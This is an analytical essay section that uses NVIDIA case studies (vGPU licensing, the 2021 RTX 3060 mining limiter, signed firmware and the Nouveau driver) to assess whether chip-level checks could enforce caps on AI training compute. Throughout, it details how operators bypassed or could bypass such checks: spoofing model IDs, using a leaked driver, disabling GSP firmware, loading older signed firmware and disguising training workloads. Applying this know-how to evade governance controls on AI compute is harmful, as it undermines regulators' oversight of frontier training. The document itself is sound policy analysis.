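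A GPU cannot determine the purpose of a training run. The same matrix multiplications could train a model to design medicines or toxins, with identical power use and operation counts. An inspector would have to examine the training data or test the finished model to find out.

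## NVIDIA's virtual GPU licence, checked in host software

A licence check needs far less information than a cap on computing, because it only has to establish that someone has paid. NVIDIA's vGPU software has such a check. It divides one physical GPU among several *virtual machines* (VMs), simulated computers that share a server but each run their own operating system. Companies use it for remote desktops, graphics workstations and AI work.

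A program called a *hypervisor* creates the VMs. NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager runs alongside it and creates the virtual GPUs, while a "guest driver" inside each VM lets programs use them. Each virtual GPU gets a fixed share of the card's memory and keeps it until someone deletes the virtual GPU, according to Wang (2025), in *[RFC v2 14/14] vfio/nvidia-vgpu*, a documentation page that an NVIDIA engineer proposed for the Linux kernel. The hypervisor, the manager and the guest drivers all run on the host's CPUs.

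The software has two separate checks, and a vGPU setup must pass both. The licence check tests whether the customer has a licence for the VM, and the model check tests whether NVIDIA supports vGPU on the card.

| | Licence check | Model check |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | In the VM | In the driver beside the hypervisor |
| What it can observe | The VM's network address, the type of virtual GPU, the licence's expiry date | The card's model number, some hardware features, whether its firmware supports vGPU |
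| What happens on failure | The GPU slows down after a grace period | The card offers no virtual GPUs |

Neither check can detect what the customer is computing. A VM that trains a model all day needs the same licence as one that sits idle.

### How a VM obtains a licence

NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes a system that works much like a lending library:

1. The customer buys a pool of licences and sets up a licence server to lend them out.
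2. An administrator creates a small file called a client configuration token and copies it into the VM. According to NVIDIA, the token lasts 12 years unless the administrator chooses another date.
3. When the VM starts, a background program requests a licence over the network. On Linux the program is called nvidia-gridd, and on Windows it is NvDisplayContainer.
4. The server lends the VM a licence, and the VM normally returns it on shutting down.

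The customer can use a licence server that NVIDIA hosts or run one in its own data centre. According to VMware's documentation, a server in the customer's data centre is not connected to NVIDIA's licensing portal, so the customer downloads licences from the portal and uploads them to the server by hand. In this setup, the program that requests the licence and the server that grants it both run on the customer's premises.

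The token, the settings and the log of licensing events are stored in the VM's own files or, on Windows, partly in its registry. The guide doesn't give a location for the borrowed licence. An administrator can see the licence's status and expiry date by running NVIDIA's nvidia-smi tool inside the VM, but not on the hypervisor.

By default, a licence lasts one day before the VM has to obtain a new one, and the administrator can set any period from ten minutes to seven days. According to the guide, a VM may fail to obtain a licence if its clock is wrong or someone has set it back by a large amount. NVIDIA may have intended this to stop people from prolonging a licence by turning back the clock, though it appears in the guide only as troubleshooting advice.

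The licence server identifies each VM by the MAC address of its network card, a number that network equipment uses to tell devices apart. This is enough to track which VMs have borrowed licences, but it doesn't prove which GPU a VM is using. A rule that licensed particular chips would need stronger identification, such as the key inside each H100 that signs its attestation reports.

The number of licences also doesn't reliably indicate the number of chips. A VM with several workstation-type virtual GPUs needs only one licence. In the version for AI work, each virtual GPU needs its own licence, but several virtual GPUs may share one card.

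### What happens without a licence

A VM without a licence starts at full speed. In the guide for release 16 of the software, NVIDIA lists what happens next:

- After 20 minutes, the software caps graphics at 15 frames per second and slows down programs that use CUDA.
- After 24 hours, the cap falls to 3 frames per second and CUDA stops working. The software also limits the GPU resources that programs can use, so some of them fail to start.

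The VM keeps requesting a licence, and full performance returns when it gets one, though some programs may need a restart. NVIDIA's guide for release 20 gives the same two time limits.

The version for AI work is stricter with VMs that never obtained a licence. NVIDIA's *Licensing* states that they drop to an idle level of computing after 20 minutes. The version is more lenient with licensed VMs that lose contact with the licence server, which keep full performance for seven days by default when NVIDIA hosts the server. Customers who run their own server can change that period.

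Seven days is reasonable for a business product, since a broken network cable shouldn't stop a hospital's computers. It would be a large allowance under a compute cap. The cluster of 1,024 H100s in the earlier example performs about 1.05 × 10^24 operations in 30 days, so in seven days it would perform:

1.05 × 10^24 × 7 ÷ 30 ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 operations

The 20-minute period would allow only about 4.9 × 10^20. A regulator could shorten the longer period, but network faults would then cause more stoppages. It could instead issue offline licences.

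In some cases, NVIDIA doesn't enforce the licence in software. For example, when a VM has a whole GPU to itself and uses it for ordinary office programs, only the licence agreement obliges the customer to pay. The nvidia-smi tool still lists the product as licensed, even though the VM has not borrowed a licence, so an inspector can't tell from that line whether the customer has paid.

### The model check in 2021

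NVIDIA reserved vGPU for its professional and data-centre cards, although many of its consumer cards had chips that could do the same work. In 2021, enthusiasts got the feature running on consumer cards. This was possible because the host software trusted a model identifier that the host itself could misreport. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack* reported that the workaround could save some users thousands of dollars.

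Tom's Hardware lists two chips from the Pascal generation, two from Turing and one from Ampere. The method worked on Linux hosts with KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. It did not work with Windows or VMware, so Tom's Hardware considered it useless for most users. NVIDIA had separately begun to let owners of consumer cards give a whole GPU to a single VM, but not share it among several.

The host supplied the model number, compared it with a list and determined whether to turn the feature on. Whoever controlled the host could therefore change the result without breaking a signature or altering a chip, which means that this kind of check constrains only operators who choose to comply.

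The licence check has a similar weakness, although it was not what failed in 2021. When NVIDIA hosts the licence server, the operator doesn't control the pool of licences and can't borrow more than it contains. But the program that requests the licence runs in the VM, and a refusal has no effect unless some component then slows the GPU down. NVIDIA's guides don't name that component. According to the guides, the grace period starts when the VM boots and the guest driver loads, which suggests that the guest driver is involved.

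Like a monitoring agent, a check that runs beside the hypervisor could constrain a cloud customer who controls only one VM, but not the cloud company that runs the host.

### What changed in later hardware and drivers

NVIDIA's list of cards that vGPU supports includes none of its GeForce consumer cards (NVIDIA, 2026). Support for Pascal cards ends with release 16, and the T4 is the only Turing card supported after release 19. Newer releases therefore leave out most of the professional models in two of the three generations involved in 2021. This doesn't disable older software that is already installed.

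NVIDIA has also been developing an open-source version of the software that runs beside the hypervisor. According to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Publishes Open-Source Linux Driver Code For GPU Virtualization "vGPU" Support*, the code works with the Ada generation, which followed Ampere in consumer cards, and with newer GPUs. Wang's proposed documentation sets four conditions before the driver treats a card as able to run vGPU:

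- The card advertises SR-IOV, a hardware feature that lets one device appear to the host as several.
- The card is on the driver's list of supported devices.
- The GSP firmware that the driver loads supports vGPU.
- The driver completes the necessary set-up.

A model number alone is therefore not enough in this design. The GSP also has a larger role, because the driver has to upload a definition of each virtual GPU type to the GSP's firmware. But the host driver still contains the list of supported devices, and the operator can edit that list.

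On Blackwell and later chips, patches posted for the nova-core driver, Wang, in *[RFC v2 00/10] gpu*, let it read the vGPU mode from the FSP, the GPU's security processor. A newer version, Wang (2026), in *[PATCH v5 0/6] gpu*, reads the mode before the GSP starts. If the driver can't determine the mode, it logs a warning and leaves vGPU off, but the GPU remains available for ordinary work.

These patches were still under review in July 2026, and customers' vGPU software doesn't appear to use nova-core yet. In its current documentation, NVIDIA lists a known problem where nova-core prevents the Virtual GPU Manager from starting on one version of Ubuntu Linux.

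An answer from the FSP is much harder to falsify at its source than a number in host software, but the host driver still reads the answer and acts on it. If an operator edits the driver to ignore the answer, the restriction holds only if the signed GSP firmware itself blocks the creation of virtual GPUs on that card. Wang's documents don't show whether it does, so it remains unclear whether newer consumer cards still have the 2021 weakness.

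### Why a weak check can still work between businesses

NVIDIA has continued to update and sell vGPU since 2021, which suggests that enough customers pay. Without figures on unlicensed use, this is weak evidence, but there are good reasons to expect most businesses to comply.

NVIDIA already relies on its contracts for some licence requirements that its software doesn't enforce. For one type of virtual GPU, which several people can use at once, the customer needs a licence for each simultaneous user, but the software enforces only one. If 50 people share a VM with this type of virtual GPU, only the contract requires the customer to pay for the other 49 licences.

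The software check supports the contract by making accidental non-payment unlikely. A company that forgets to buy licences will soon notice that its desktops have slowed to 15 frames per second. Altering the software to avoid the slowdown is a deliberate act that would be hard to explain to a court or an auditor, and engineers who leave the company on bad terms could report it.

Support is another reason to buy a licence. Tom's Hardware points out that part of the price of vGPU pays for testing with the makers of professional software. A bank with 5,000 virtual desktops wants updates and help when something fails, and it can hardly ask NVIDIA to support an unlicensed installation. An enthusiast with one card at home gives up much less by going without a licence.

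Software suppliers often reserve a contractual right to audit their customers. An auditor could use the VM's log, which records when the VM acquires a licence, returns it or fails to get one. But a documented Windows setting turns the log off, so the auditor would do better to compare the number of VMs with the number of licences purchased. That comparison requires access to the customer's premises or records, and would work even if the software had no licence check.

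The strength of this pressure depends on what the operator could gain. Breaking the contract pays, in money terms, only if:

gain from cheating > chance of being caught × loss if caught

A check that protects licence fees may not be adequate for a rule about frontier AI, because an AI company could gain far more by breaking the rule. To use invented figures, suppose a company could save $200,000 by not buying licences, with a 5 per cent chance of being caught, and would lose $10 million in damages and lost business if it is caught. Its expected loss is $500,000, so it should buy the licences. Now suppose an AI company would gain $500 million by exceeding a compute cap. With the same chance of being caught, the loss would have to be more than $10 billion to deter it.

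The penalty also has to matter to the operator. A cloud company with customers, lenders and a continuing need for NVIDIA's chips has a lot to lose from breaking its contract. A smuggler who bought the chips through a shell company may have no contract with NVIDIA, and probably never expected technical support.

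## The 2021 mining limiter, split between driver, firmware and chip

In February 2021, NVIDIA launched a consumer card, the GeForce RTX 3060, with a limiter that detected one workload, mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and cut its speed by about half. The limiter therefore depended on what the card was computing, unlike NVIDIA's vGPU checks.

At the time, Ethereum paid *miners* to help run its network. Their computers competed to find numbers whose hashes met a set condition, so a card that could try more hashes per second earned its owner more. An ordinary graphics card could try tens of millions of hashes per second (MH/s). *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) describes how miners were buying cards in bulk and leaving few for gamers. NVIDIA wanted the RTX 3060 to go to gamers, and offered miners a separate line of cards without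 display outputs.

### What the limiter had to recognise

NVIDIA never published the limiter's design. Its announcement, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), says only that the drivers detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum algorithm. *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* (Smith, 2021) explains why detecting the algorithm was fairly easy. The speed of the card's memory limits Ethereum mining, and nearly all of the mining program's memory accesses go to random locations, which sets it apart from games and even from other computing. Smith had not seen the limiter slow down any other program on the RTX 3060.

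Miners also had little freedom to change the calculation. They all had to compute the same public function, because the network would reject a wrong answer. Developers can train a useful AI model in many different ways, so training is harder to target.

The limiter also used clues about the computer around the card, including a very narrow connection to the motherboard and the absence of a monitor (Smith, *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, 2021). Both are common in mining rigs, which hold many cards, and rare in gaming PCs. They are weak evidence, though, because the owner decides how to set up the computer.

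It is unclear which code detected mining. A "driver" download from NVIDIA contains both the kernel driver and the library that programs use, and the library could have examined a mining program as it loaded. But testers found that on some set-ups the card slowed down only after a few minutes of mining, which fits better with code that monitored the card's activity over time.

The detector was also narrow, because NVIDIA had built the limiter only for Ethereum. In early March, miners claimed to have defeated it, but TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* reported that the algorithm appeared to be Octopus, which a different currency used. Tyson (2021) describes similar stories in which the miners turned out to be collecting another coin, so they had not broken the limiter.

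### The "secure handshake"

When NVIDIA announced the limiter, Smith and Cutress warned that miners would need only one hacked driver, which would work on every RTX 3060. Bryan Del Rizzo, an NVIDIA spokesman, replied on Twitter that the limiter relied on a "secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS".

The BIOS here is the graphics card's start-up firmware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* (2021), owners of recent NVIDIA cards could replace it with another official version but could not edit it, because NVIDIA had encrypted it since the Turing generation. XDA Developers reported in *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked* that NVIDIA said going back to an older driver would not restore the mining speed.

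In *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (2021), Smith adds that NVIDIA relied on signature checks for both the BIOS and the driver. A card can check the signature on code it loads itself, but verifying code that runs on the host's CPU is much harder. Perhaps the driver package included signed code for the GPU's own processors, or the driver had to prove that it held a secret. Either method could show that a driver came from NVIDIA, but not that it contained the limit.

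### Driver 470.05

In the second week of March 2021, NVIDIA released a test driver, version 470.05, to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows Insider programme. On 15 March, the Japanese site PC Watch reported that this driver removed the limit when combined with a modified BIOS. Within hours, the German site Hardwareluxx found that the driver worked just as well with the original BIOS. Its card's hash rate rose from 21.7 to over 41 MH/s, according to bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021).

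Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* describes a similar test in which changing only the driver raised the speed from just under 22 to just under 42 MH/s. Many reports gave 48 to 50 MH/s, but Legit Reviews reached those speeds only by also overclocking the card's memory.

Legit Reviews estimated that a card mining at 50 MH/s would earn $5.70 a day, or $5.35 after electricity, and would repay its $329 price in about 62 days. At 22 MH/s and the same electricity cost, it would earn about $2.15 a day after electricity and take five months. Mining could therefore still make money at March 2021 prices even when the limiter worked, whereas a licence check that stopped the GPU would have ended the income.

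The new driver removed the limit only in some setups. Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA attempts to close the stable door after the horse has bolted* cites Hardwareluxx's finding that the card had to be the computer's main graphics card and have a display connected. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* reports further conditions for computers with several cards.

| Set-up with driver 470.05 | Result |
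|---|---|
| Main card, display connected | Full speed |
| Main card, no display | The limit returned after a few minutes |
| Additional cards | Limited in Hardwareluxx's tests; PC Gamer reported full speed in some set-ups |
| Cards on the extension cables common in large rigs | Limited |
| Linux | No such driver |

Smith notes that industrial miners preferred Linux, so the conditions in the last two rows probably spared NVIDIA the worst of the damage. The checks on the card's surroundings were crude, but some still worked after the main check failed.

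NVIDIA withdrew the driver by 16 March. The company said the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter "in some configurations". People had already copied the file to other sites. The driver had no expiry date, so Smith expected miners on Windows to be able to use it indefinitely.

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* (2021) concluded that the limiter had been "purely driver based" all along, and guessed that NVIDIA had forgotten to add it to a parallel version of the code. NVIDIA's statement instead suggests that the driver contained extra code that turned the limiter off. The tests can't show which explanation is right, but they do show that the card and its BIOS accepted a driver that lifted the limit. The handshake may still have worked as NVIDIA designed it, because it was meant to ensure that the driver was genuine,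 and this driver was.

### A minimum driver for new cards

To fix this, NVIDIA made new cards reject the old driver. On 29 April, it released driver 466.27, which was required for RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May, according to release notes quoted in ComputerBase's *GeForce 466.27 WHQL* (2021).

Driver 466.27 is newer than 470.05, despite its lower number, because NVIDIA was developing two series of drivers in parallel. A card that only required "466.27 or higher" would have accepted the faulty 470.05, so NVIDIA must have used some other test. igor'sLAB's *Is the Empire striking back?*, citing a Taiwanese graphics card maker, reports that the new cards had a chip called GA106-302 with a new hardware identifier. Driver 470.05 did not recognise the identifier and so could not run the card.

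Smith made an "educated guess" that NVIDIA had also blown one or more fuses in the new chips. The fuses would make the chip reject older BIOS versions, the new BIOS would require a recent driver, and the driver would help enforce the limit. If he was right, the chip and BIOS prevented users from using an older driver, much as rollback protection does with older firmware, but part of the enforcement still ran on the host.

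On 18 May, NVIDIA extended the limiter to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR). Their BIOS required driver 466.71 or later, according to Smith. Cards people had already bought kept their full mining speed, as NVIDIA confirmed in Wuebbling, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. NVIDIA had little choice, since their owners could keep using old drivers.

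### How miners recovered the speed

By August 2021, the mining program NBMiner could reach about 70 per cent of full speed on LHR cards, according to *NiceHash Officially Cracks NVIDIA LHR Limiter On Windows Linux Platforms*. Other miners used the capacity that the limiter left idle by mining a second currency at the same time as Ethereum.

On 7 May 2022, NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, announced a workaround that restored full mining speed, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). An independent test on an RTX 3080 Ti reached 117 MH/s, compared with 85 to 88 MH/s using earlier workarounds, as PC Gamer reported in *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. Some owners of other cards saw no improvement. A third version of the limiter, on the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, lasted a little longer before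 NiceHash recovered 90 per cent of the speed on those cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

NiceHash did not reveal its method, as Club386 noted in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*, so outsiders cannot be sure which layer failed. Later that month, NVIDIA's driver 512.95 restored the limit, but owners who stayed on an older driver kept their full speed, according to Murtaza (2022), in *Nvidia's latest Game Ready 512.95 driver restores LHR crypto mining limiter*. This suggests that the workaround depended on something in the driver, and that NVIDIA could not raise the minimum driver version on cards it had already sold.

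The limiter still reduced output by around 35 per cent over the first year for a miner who mined only Ethereum and used only the public tools. LHR cards ran at about half speed for roughly their first three months and at about 70 per cent for the next nine. That was useful to a company trying to steer customers during a shortage. A cap on AI training would need to do better, because a company that trains at 65 per cent of full speed can complete the same amount of computation by running about 50 per cent longer.

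The limiter lost its purpose on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports that NVIDIA's driver 522.25 stopped applying the limit a month later, and that the release notes did not mention the change. PC Gamer tested the driver with Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm, and an RTX 3080 Ti's hash rate rose from 75 to 103 MH/s (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, 2022). *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* (Shilov, 2022) reports the same change in a Linux driver.

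### What moving the limiter into firmware would cure

Of the limiter's weaknesses, firmware would help most with its dependence on the driver. The March 2021 and October 2022 drivers both lifted the limit without a BIOS change, so either the driver itself slowed the card, or firmware slowed it and the driver could turn that off. If signed firmware had measured the work, decided whether to limit it and slowed the chip, replacing the driver would not have lifted the limit, provided that the host could not disable the limit or the firmware.

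Putting the limiter in firmware would not have prevented the mistake with driver 470.05. If NVIDIA put a compute cap in signed firmware, its engineers might still build an uncapped version to test chips at full speed. If that version leaked with a valid signature, every GPU that trusts the same key would accept it. The signature would make the leak more valuable because operators would need no skill to use the file.

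Rollback protection helps only on chips whose counter has moved past the leaked version. An operator who wants to exceed the cap will refuse the update that raises the counter, just as miners kept their old drivers. The chipmaker could instead make firmware stop working after a set date unless it is updated. CNAS proposes a similar rule, that a chip must have up-to-date firmware to operate. The chipmaker could also sign test versions so that they run only on particular chips in its own laboratories. A leaked copy would then not run elsewhere, but a mistake in the final release would still affect every customer.

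Firmware solves only part of the separate problem of recognising forbidden work. Moving the detector into the GPU would stop the operator from editing its code or feeding it false readings, but the operator could still change the work until the detector no longer recognised it. NBMiner's developers may have reached 70 per cent this way, by finding a pattern of mining that the detector tolerated, but they could also have interfered with the driver.

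AI developers have more room for such changes than miners did. Rahman and Tajdari showed in experiments with disguised training that some disguises work even when the readings are genuine. A stricter detector would catch more of them but would also slow down more permitted work. A false alarm that lowers a gamer's frame rate by a few frames per second would be much more serious for a hospital or a bank that runs its AI models on the same chips. A licence that counts all computing, whatever its purpose, needs no detector, but law-abiding users then need licences too.

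## Signed GPU firmware and the open-source Nouveau driver

Part of NVIDIA's mining limiter depended on host software, so its failure is weak evidence about how well signed firmware resists a computer's owner. A longer test began in 2014, when NVIDIA started to require signed firmware for some GPU functions. This was a problem for Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA cards, whose developers had worked largely without NVIDIA's help and relied on reverse engineering, working out how the cards operate by studying their behaviour. Nouveau's developers and users had full control of their own computers, as an operator under a governance rule would. They could change any line of the driver or the operating system, but they could not sign firmware.

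### Clock speeds and fans

*NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security* (Ritger, 2014), an email from NVIDIA to the Nouveau developers, announced that some functions on the new Maxwell chips would be available only to firmware that NVIDIA had signed for the Falcons, the small control processors inside the GPU. Ritger described the set of restricted functions as "pretty small" but expected it to grow over later generations. According to Slashdot's *NVIDIA Begins Requiring Signed GPU Firmware Images*, the first restrictions affected some functions that manage the card's temperature.

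NVIDIA began requiring signed firmware with the second generation of Maxwell chips, sold as the GeForce GTX 900 series. Nouveau's developers waited 17 months for the first signed files, which Courbot (2016) submitted to the firmware collection that Linux distributions use, in *Signed firmware for NVIDIA Maxwell 2 GPUs*. The files let Nouveau produce 3D graphics on these cards, but Phoronix reported in *NVIDIA's Signed Firmware Blobs Land In Linux-Firmware Git* that the driver still lacked reclocking, the ability to change a card's clock speeds.

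A GPU starts at a low clock speed, and reclocking raises the speed for demanding work. Under Nouveau, a GTX 900 card stayed at its starting speed even during a game. Running faster produces more heat, so the fans have to speed up too. On these cards, fan control required signed firmware for the power management unit, another small processor in the GPU, and NVIDIA had not released that firmware.

In November 2017, the Nouveau developer Karol Herbst posted 32 patches that let users manually raise the clock speed of GTX 900 cards. Larabel (2017), in *GeForce GTX 900 Series Re-Clocking Patches Updated By Karol Herbst*, explained that they were practical only where the GPU did not control its own fans, which meant laptops, fanless cards, and cards whose owners controlled the fans separately. The patches did not cover the next generation, Pascal. In 2023, Phoronix's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock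 Broken* still described the older GTX 700 series as the one Nouveau supported best, while later cards were stuck at their starting speeds.

On the GTX 900 cards, Herbst could change the clock speed but could not keep an ordinary card cool at that speed. A chipmaker could similarly make a GPU unusable without the firmware that contains a governance check. Fan control would be a poor choice for enforcing this on an AI server, because many data-centre cards have no fans of their own and rely on the server's. Herbst's patches were useful for such cards, among others. Memory set-up or power delivery would be harder for an operator to replace.

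### NVIDIA's GSP firmware in Linux 6.7

Nouveau reached full clock speeds on newer cards because NVIDIA supplied signed firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP). That firmware handles nearly all of the card's power management, according to *drm nouveau GSP support for 6.7-rc1* (2023), the request to add this support to Linux. NVIDIA allowed Linux distributions to ship the firmware, and the new Nouveau code entered Linux in November 2023, for version 6.7.

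*A Nouveau graphics driver update* (Corbet, 2023) reports a talk in which Dave Airlie, who maintains the Linux kernel's graphics code, said the kernel could now run NVIDIA GPUs at full speed. This support was on by default only for the Ada generation, and owners of Turing and Ampere cards had to turn it on themselves. Nouveau could not yet run compute programs, so it could not be used to train AI models.

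Nouveau could not read the card's sensors through the new firmware. A monitoring agent that relied on Nouveau would have received no temperature readings, even though the firmware was genuine.

The new code did not help owners of GTX 900, Pascal and Volta cards, which have no GSP. For some Turing cards, it added the functions that Nouveau had lacked. In *Enable DRM_NOUVEAU_GSP_DEFAULT for Nvidia*, Iam_Tj asked the Linux distribution Debian to turn the support on by default, because without it Nouveau could not control the fans on these cards or run three monitors.

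Nouveau's intended successor, Nova, depends on NVIDIA's firmware. Phoronix's *The New Rust-Written NVIDIA "NOVA" Driver Submitted Ahead Of Linux 6.15* explains that its developers limited it to Turing and newer GPUs so that the GSP could do much of the work. The first version had about 1,200 lines, more than 400 of them documentation. By autumn 2026, according to IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA vuole cambiare completamente i driver Linux*, Nova could start the GSP on GPUs from Turing to Blackwell, but running CUDA programs was still a future goal. NVIDIA and Red Hat, a Linux company, are developing Nova together and hope it will eventually replace the open-source kernel modules that NVIDIA distributes separately from Linux.

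If they succeed, the standard host driver for NVIDIA GPUs will be public code inside Linux that any operator can edit and rebuild, but the GSP firmware will still need NVIDIA's signature. Tom's Hardware's *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features* describes an experimental driver with the same division. Its independent developer claims that it removes several limits in NVIDIA's host software, but it still needs NVIDIA's firmware files.

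### How much the Nouveau case proves

The case supports the view that signatures hold where driver checks fail. Nouveau's developers were skilled, and some were professionals, such as its longtime maintainer, Ben Skeggs, who worked at Red Hat, as Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7* notes. They had physical access to the cards and could edit everything on the host. Even so, more than nine years passed between Ritger's email and the Linux 6.7 code, which works only with firmware NVIDIA has signed. By contrast, the mining limiter failed within weeks when NVIDIA released the wrong driver, and enthusiasts got past the vGPU model check by changing what the host reported.

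But Nouveau's developers wanted a lawful way to support the cards that Linux distributions could ship and other people could maintain. A leaked signing key or a security hole would have been little use to them, because distributions would have been reluctant to ship code that relied on either, and NVIDIA could have closed the hole in its next chip. The developers also had a reason to wait, because Ritger's email had raised the possibility of releasing signed firmware for Nouveau. An operator who wants to exceed a compute cap needs only a method that works on its own servers, and can keep the method secret.

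There was also little to gain from breaking the signature, because anyone who wanted full speed from a GTX 900 card could install NVIDIA's proprietary driver for free. The AI company in the earlier example, which stood to gain $500 million by exceeding a cap, would have no such alternative and could afford to pay specialists for years. Nouveau's long wait therefore doesn't show how long a signature would hold against that company.

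In 2023, Phoronix and HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools* reported that new tools had broken the signature lock on the BIOS of GeForce cards, more fully for Pascal and Turing than for Ampere and Ada. The claim shows why the Nouveau developers' lack of success is poor evidence that nobody could succeed. It does not show that anyone can run altered GSP code on a data-centre GPU, because the BIOS is separate from the GSP firmware.

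### Running a GPU without GSP firmware

An operator could also bypass a check in GSP firmware without breaking a signature, by using NVIDIA's documented setting to turn that firmware off. Whether the setting works depends on whether the operator uses the open-source or proprietary version of NVIDIA's Linux kernel modules. Operators using the open modules cannot disable GSP firmware, according to *Known Issues*, a page in NVIDIA's vGPU software documentation. These modules need at least a Turing GPU because they depend on the GSP, according to Gerke's *Mehr Leistung und weniger Einschränkungen*.

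The proprietary modules can run with GSP firmware turned off. NVIDIA lists Turing, Ampere, Ada and Hopper as the generations that they support, and requires the open modules for Blackwell and anything later. For the main data-centre GPUs, this gives the following picture:

| Generation and example | Can it run without GSP firmware? |
|---|---|
| Volta, V100 | Yes, it has no GSP |
| Turing, T4 | Yes, with the proprietary modules |
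| Ampere, A100 | Yes, with the proprietary modules |
| Ada, L40S | Probably, with the proprietary modules |
| Hopper, H100 | Probably, with the proprietary modules |
| Blackwell, B200 | Not with NVIDIA's current drivers |

The evidence is best for the T4 and A100. NVIDIA's *Chapter 43. GSP Firmware*, in the manual for driver version 525.53, lists both among the "few select products" that used GSP firmware by default and describes how to turn it off. It also states that the firmware did not yet handle power management correctly. By version 575.64, the firmware had become the default for all GPUs from Turing onwards, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, but the setting to turn it off remained. NVIDIA's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*, in the version 595.84 manual for the FreeBSD operating system, still describes that setting.

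The evidence that an H100 can run without GSP firmware is indirect. The proprietary modules support Hopper, and NVIDIA's description of the setting does not exclude it. The H100 is missing from the list in the 525.53 manual, so if that driver supported the card, it presumably ran it without GSP firmware. In the forum thread *Nvidia-smi recognize H100 when Firmware is disable*, a user reported in 2024 that an H100 passed NVIDIA's sample CUDA programs with the firmware turned off. But the card had memory faults and had failed earlier tests, and the supplier later replaced it. Passing a few sample programs also doesn't show that eight H100s could train a large model together at full speed.

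Some Hopper products are an exception. Grace Hopper, which combines a Hopper GPU with NVIDIA's Grace CPU, requires the open modules, according to Tom's Hardware. It therefore can't run without GSP firmware under NVIDIA's drivers.

Turning the firmware off seems to have few drawbacks for an operator. NVIDIA compares the open modules with the proprietary ones running without the firmware, and says the open modules start the GPU more slowly and can use slightly more power. The operator would lose some features that only the open modules offer, such as confidential computing and a faster way to load data from storage. An AI company training its own models on its own servers can do without confidential computing.

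A regulator could use that dependence by requiring confidential computing, which would force the operator to install the open modules and therefore run the GSP firmware. The GPU's signed attestation reports could show that confidential computing was on. The regulator would need regular reports, because an operator could produce one and then restart the server with the proprietary modules. It would also need a rule for what happens when the reports stop.

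The setting affects only the GSP. A check in the firmware of the H100's security processor would still run, although it could do little more than keep an unlicensed GPU from starting.

The hardware's own requirements are less clear. Nouveau needs GSP firmware for Ada cards, as Phoronix reports, but NVIDIA's proprietary modules apparently don't, so Nouveau's requirement must come from how its developers wrote the driver. On Blackwell, too, the requirement may come from the drivers rather than the chip. NVIDIA's drivers always use the GSP there, but its public documents don't establish that the chip can't compute without it. Writing a driver to find out would be a large project, and the driver might still need other code that only NVIDIA can sign.

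### Loading an older signed version

An operator who cannot turn the GSP firmware off can still choose which signed version to load. If NVIDIA added a licence check in a new version, the operator could keep using an older one unless rollback protection blocked it.

The public documents show such protection only for parts of the start-up code. On Ampere, a version fuse covers Booter, the program that starts the GSP. The Linux kernel documentation mentions no minimum version for Hopper or Blackwell. NVIDIA's rule against returning a Hopper GPU to firmware 1.7.1 probably applies to firmware stored on the board, since GSP files share the driver's version numbers.

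NVIDIA could extend the early code's protection to the GSP by writing a new version of Booter that refuses GSP firmware older than version 600, then using the fuse to block older versions of Booter. On Hopper and Blackwell, the code that loads the GSP firmware could apply the same test. None of the public documents describes such a rule, though NVIDIA may have an unpublished one.

Nouveau offers some evidence that the GPUs accept old GSP firmware. The interface between the driver and the firmware changes from one version to the next, so in 2023 the developers picked one release and planned to stay with it "for as long as possible". The later request to Debian still lists 535.113.01 as the matching version. By May 2025, Skeggs (2025), by then writing from an NVIDIA address, was adding support for version 570.144 in *add support for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs*. If NVIDIA had made the GPUs reject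 the earlier release, Nouveau would have stopped working with GSP firmware on computers that had not yet received the newer code.

That is also a reason for NVIDIA not to raise the minimum version often. Each firmware version needs matching code in the driver, and Airlie said in reply to Skeggs that continuing to add versions might become "painful". Corbet gives the size of the firmware files as 20 to 30 megabytes, with two for each device, and a computer has to store every version that its kernels might need. If a GPU suddenly required version 600, honest customers with older Linux installations would be unable to use it until somebody updated their systems, as would the operators whom the check was meant to stop.

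Staying on an old version also has drawbacks for the operator. Old GSP firmware needs an old kernel driver, and NVIDIA's installation instructions require the kernel modules and the rest of the driver software to have matching versions. The operator would in effect have to freeze all of this software and go without security fixes and support for new features. That becomes harder every year for a business with thousands of ordinary users, but an AI company that wants to finish one large training run could probably freeze its software for six months without much trouble.

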